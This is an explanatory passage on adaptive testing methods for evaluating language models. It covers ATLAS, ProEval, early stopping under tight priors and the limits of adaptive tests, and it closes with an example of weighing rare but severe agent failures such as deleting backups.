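Adaptive testing can make such evaluations much shorter. *Adaptive Testing for LLM Evaluation* (2025) describes ATLAS, which estimates a model's overall ability by choosing the most informative questions based on the model's earlier answers. After a minimum number of questions, it stops when the standard error is small enough or when it reaches a maximum. It uses about 90% fewer questions than full benchmarks. The maximum largely guarantees that reduction, so the more important evidence is how closely the short tests match the full ones. The researchers check this by comparing their estimates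 with results from the whole question bank.

An accurate overall score can still miss a rare but dangerous failure. *ProEval* (2026) therefore uses one rule to estimate performance and another to find failures. The first chooses tests that minimize posterior variance. The second balances exploring uncertain areas against searching where failures already seem likely. Evaluators concerned with safety would usually need both.

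A tight prior can make an evaluation stop too soon. *Beyond Fixed Benchmarks and Worst-Case Attacks* (2026) warns that it can produce a small standard error before there are enough test results to estimate the model's ability well. In the Beta model, for example, a Beta(50, 50) prior has a standard deviation of 0.05 before the first test. The paper's method also requires the estimate itself to stabilize before testing stops.

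*Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026) describes other drawbacks of adaptive tests. The tests take longer to run because each round depends on the previous one. Different models answer different questions, which makes their scores harder to compare and reproduce, and the selected questions may not represent the full benchmark.

Evaluators must also consider how much harm a failure could do. If an agent succeeds in all 300 tests of a task, a uniform prior gives its success rate a posterior standard deviation of about 0.003, and a rule that prioritizes high variance would direct further tests elsewhere. But there is still a 5% chance that the true failure rate exceeds 1%. That risk may be acceptable if the agent is sorting email, but not if a failure could delete the only backups.
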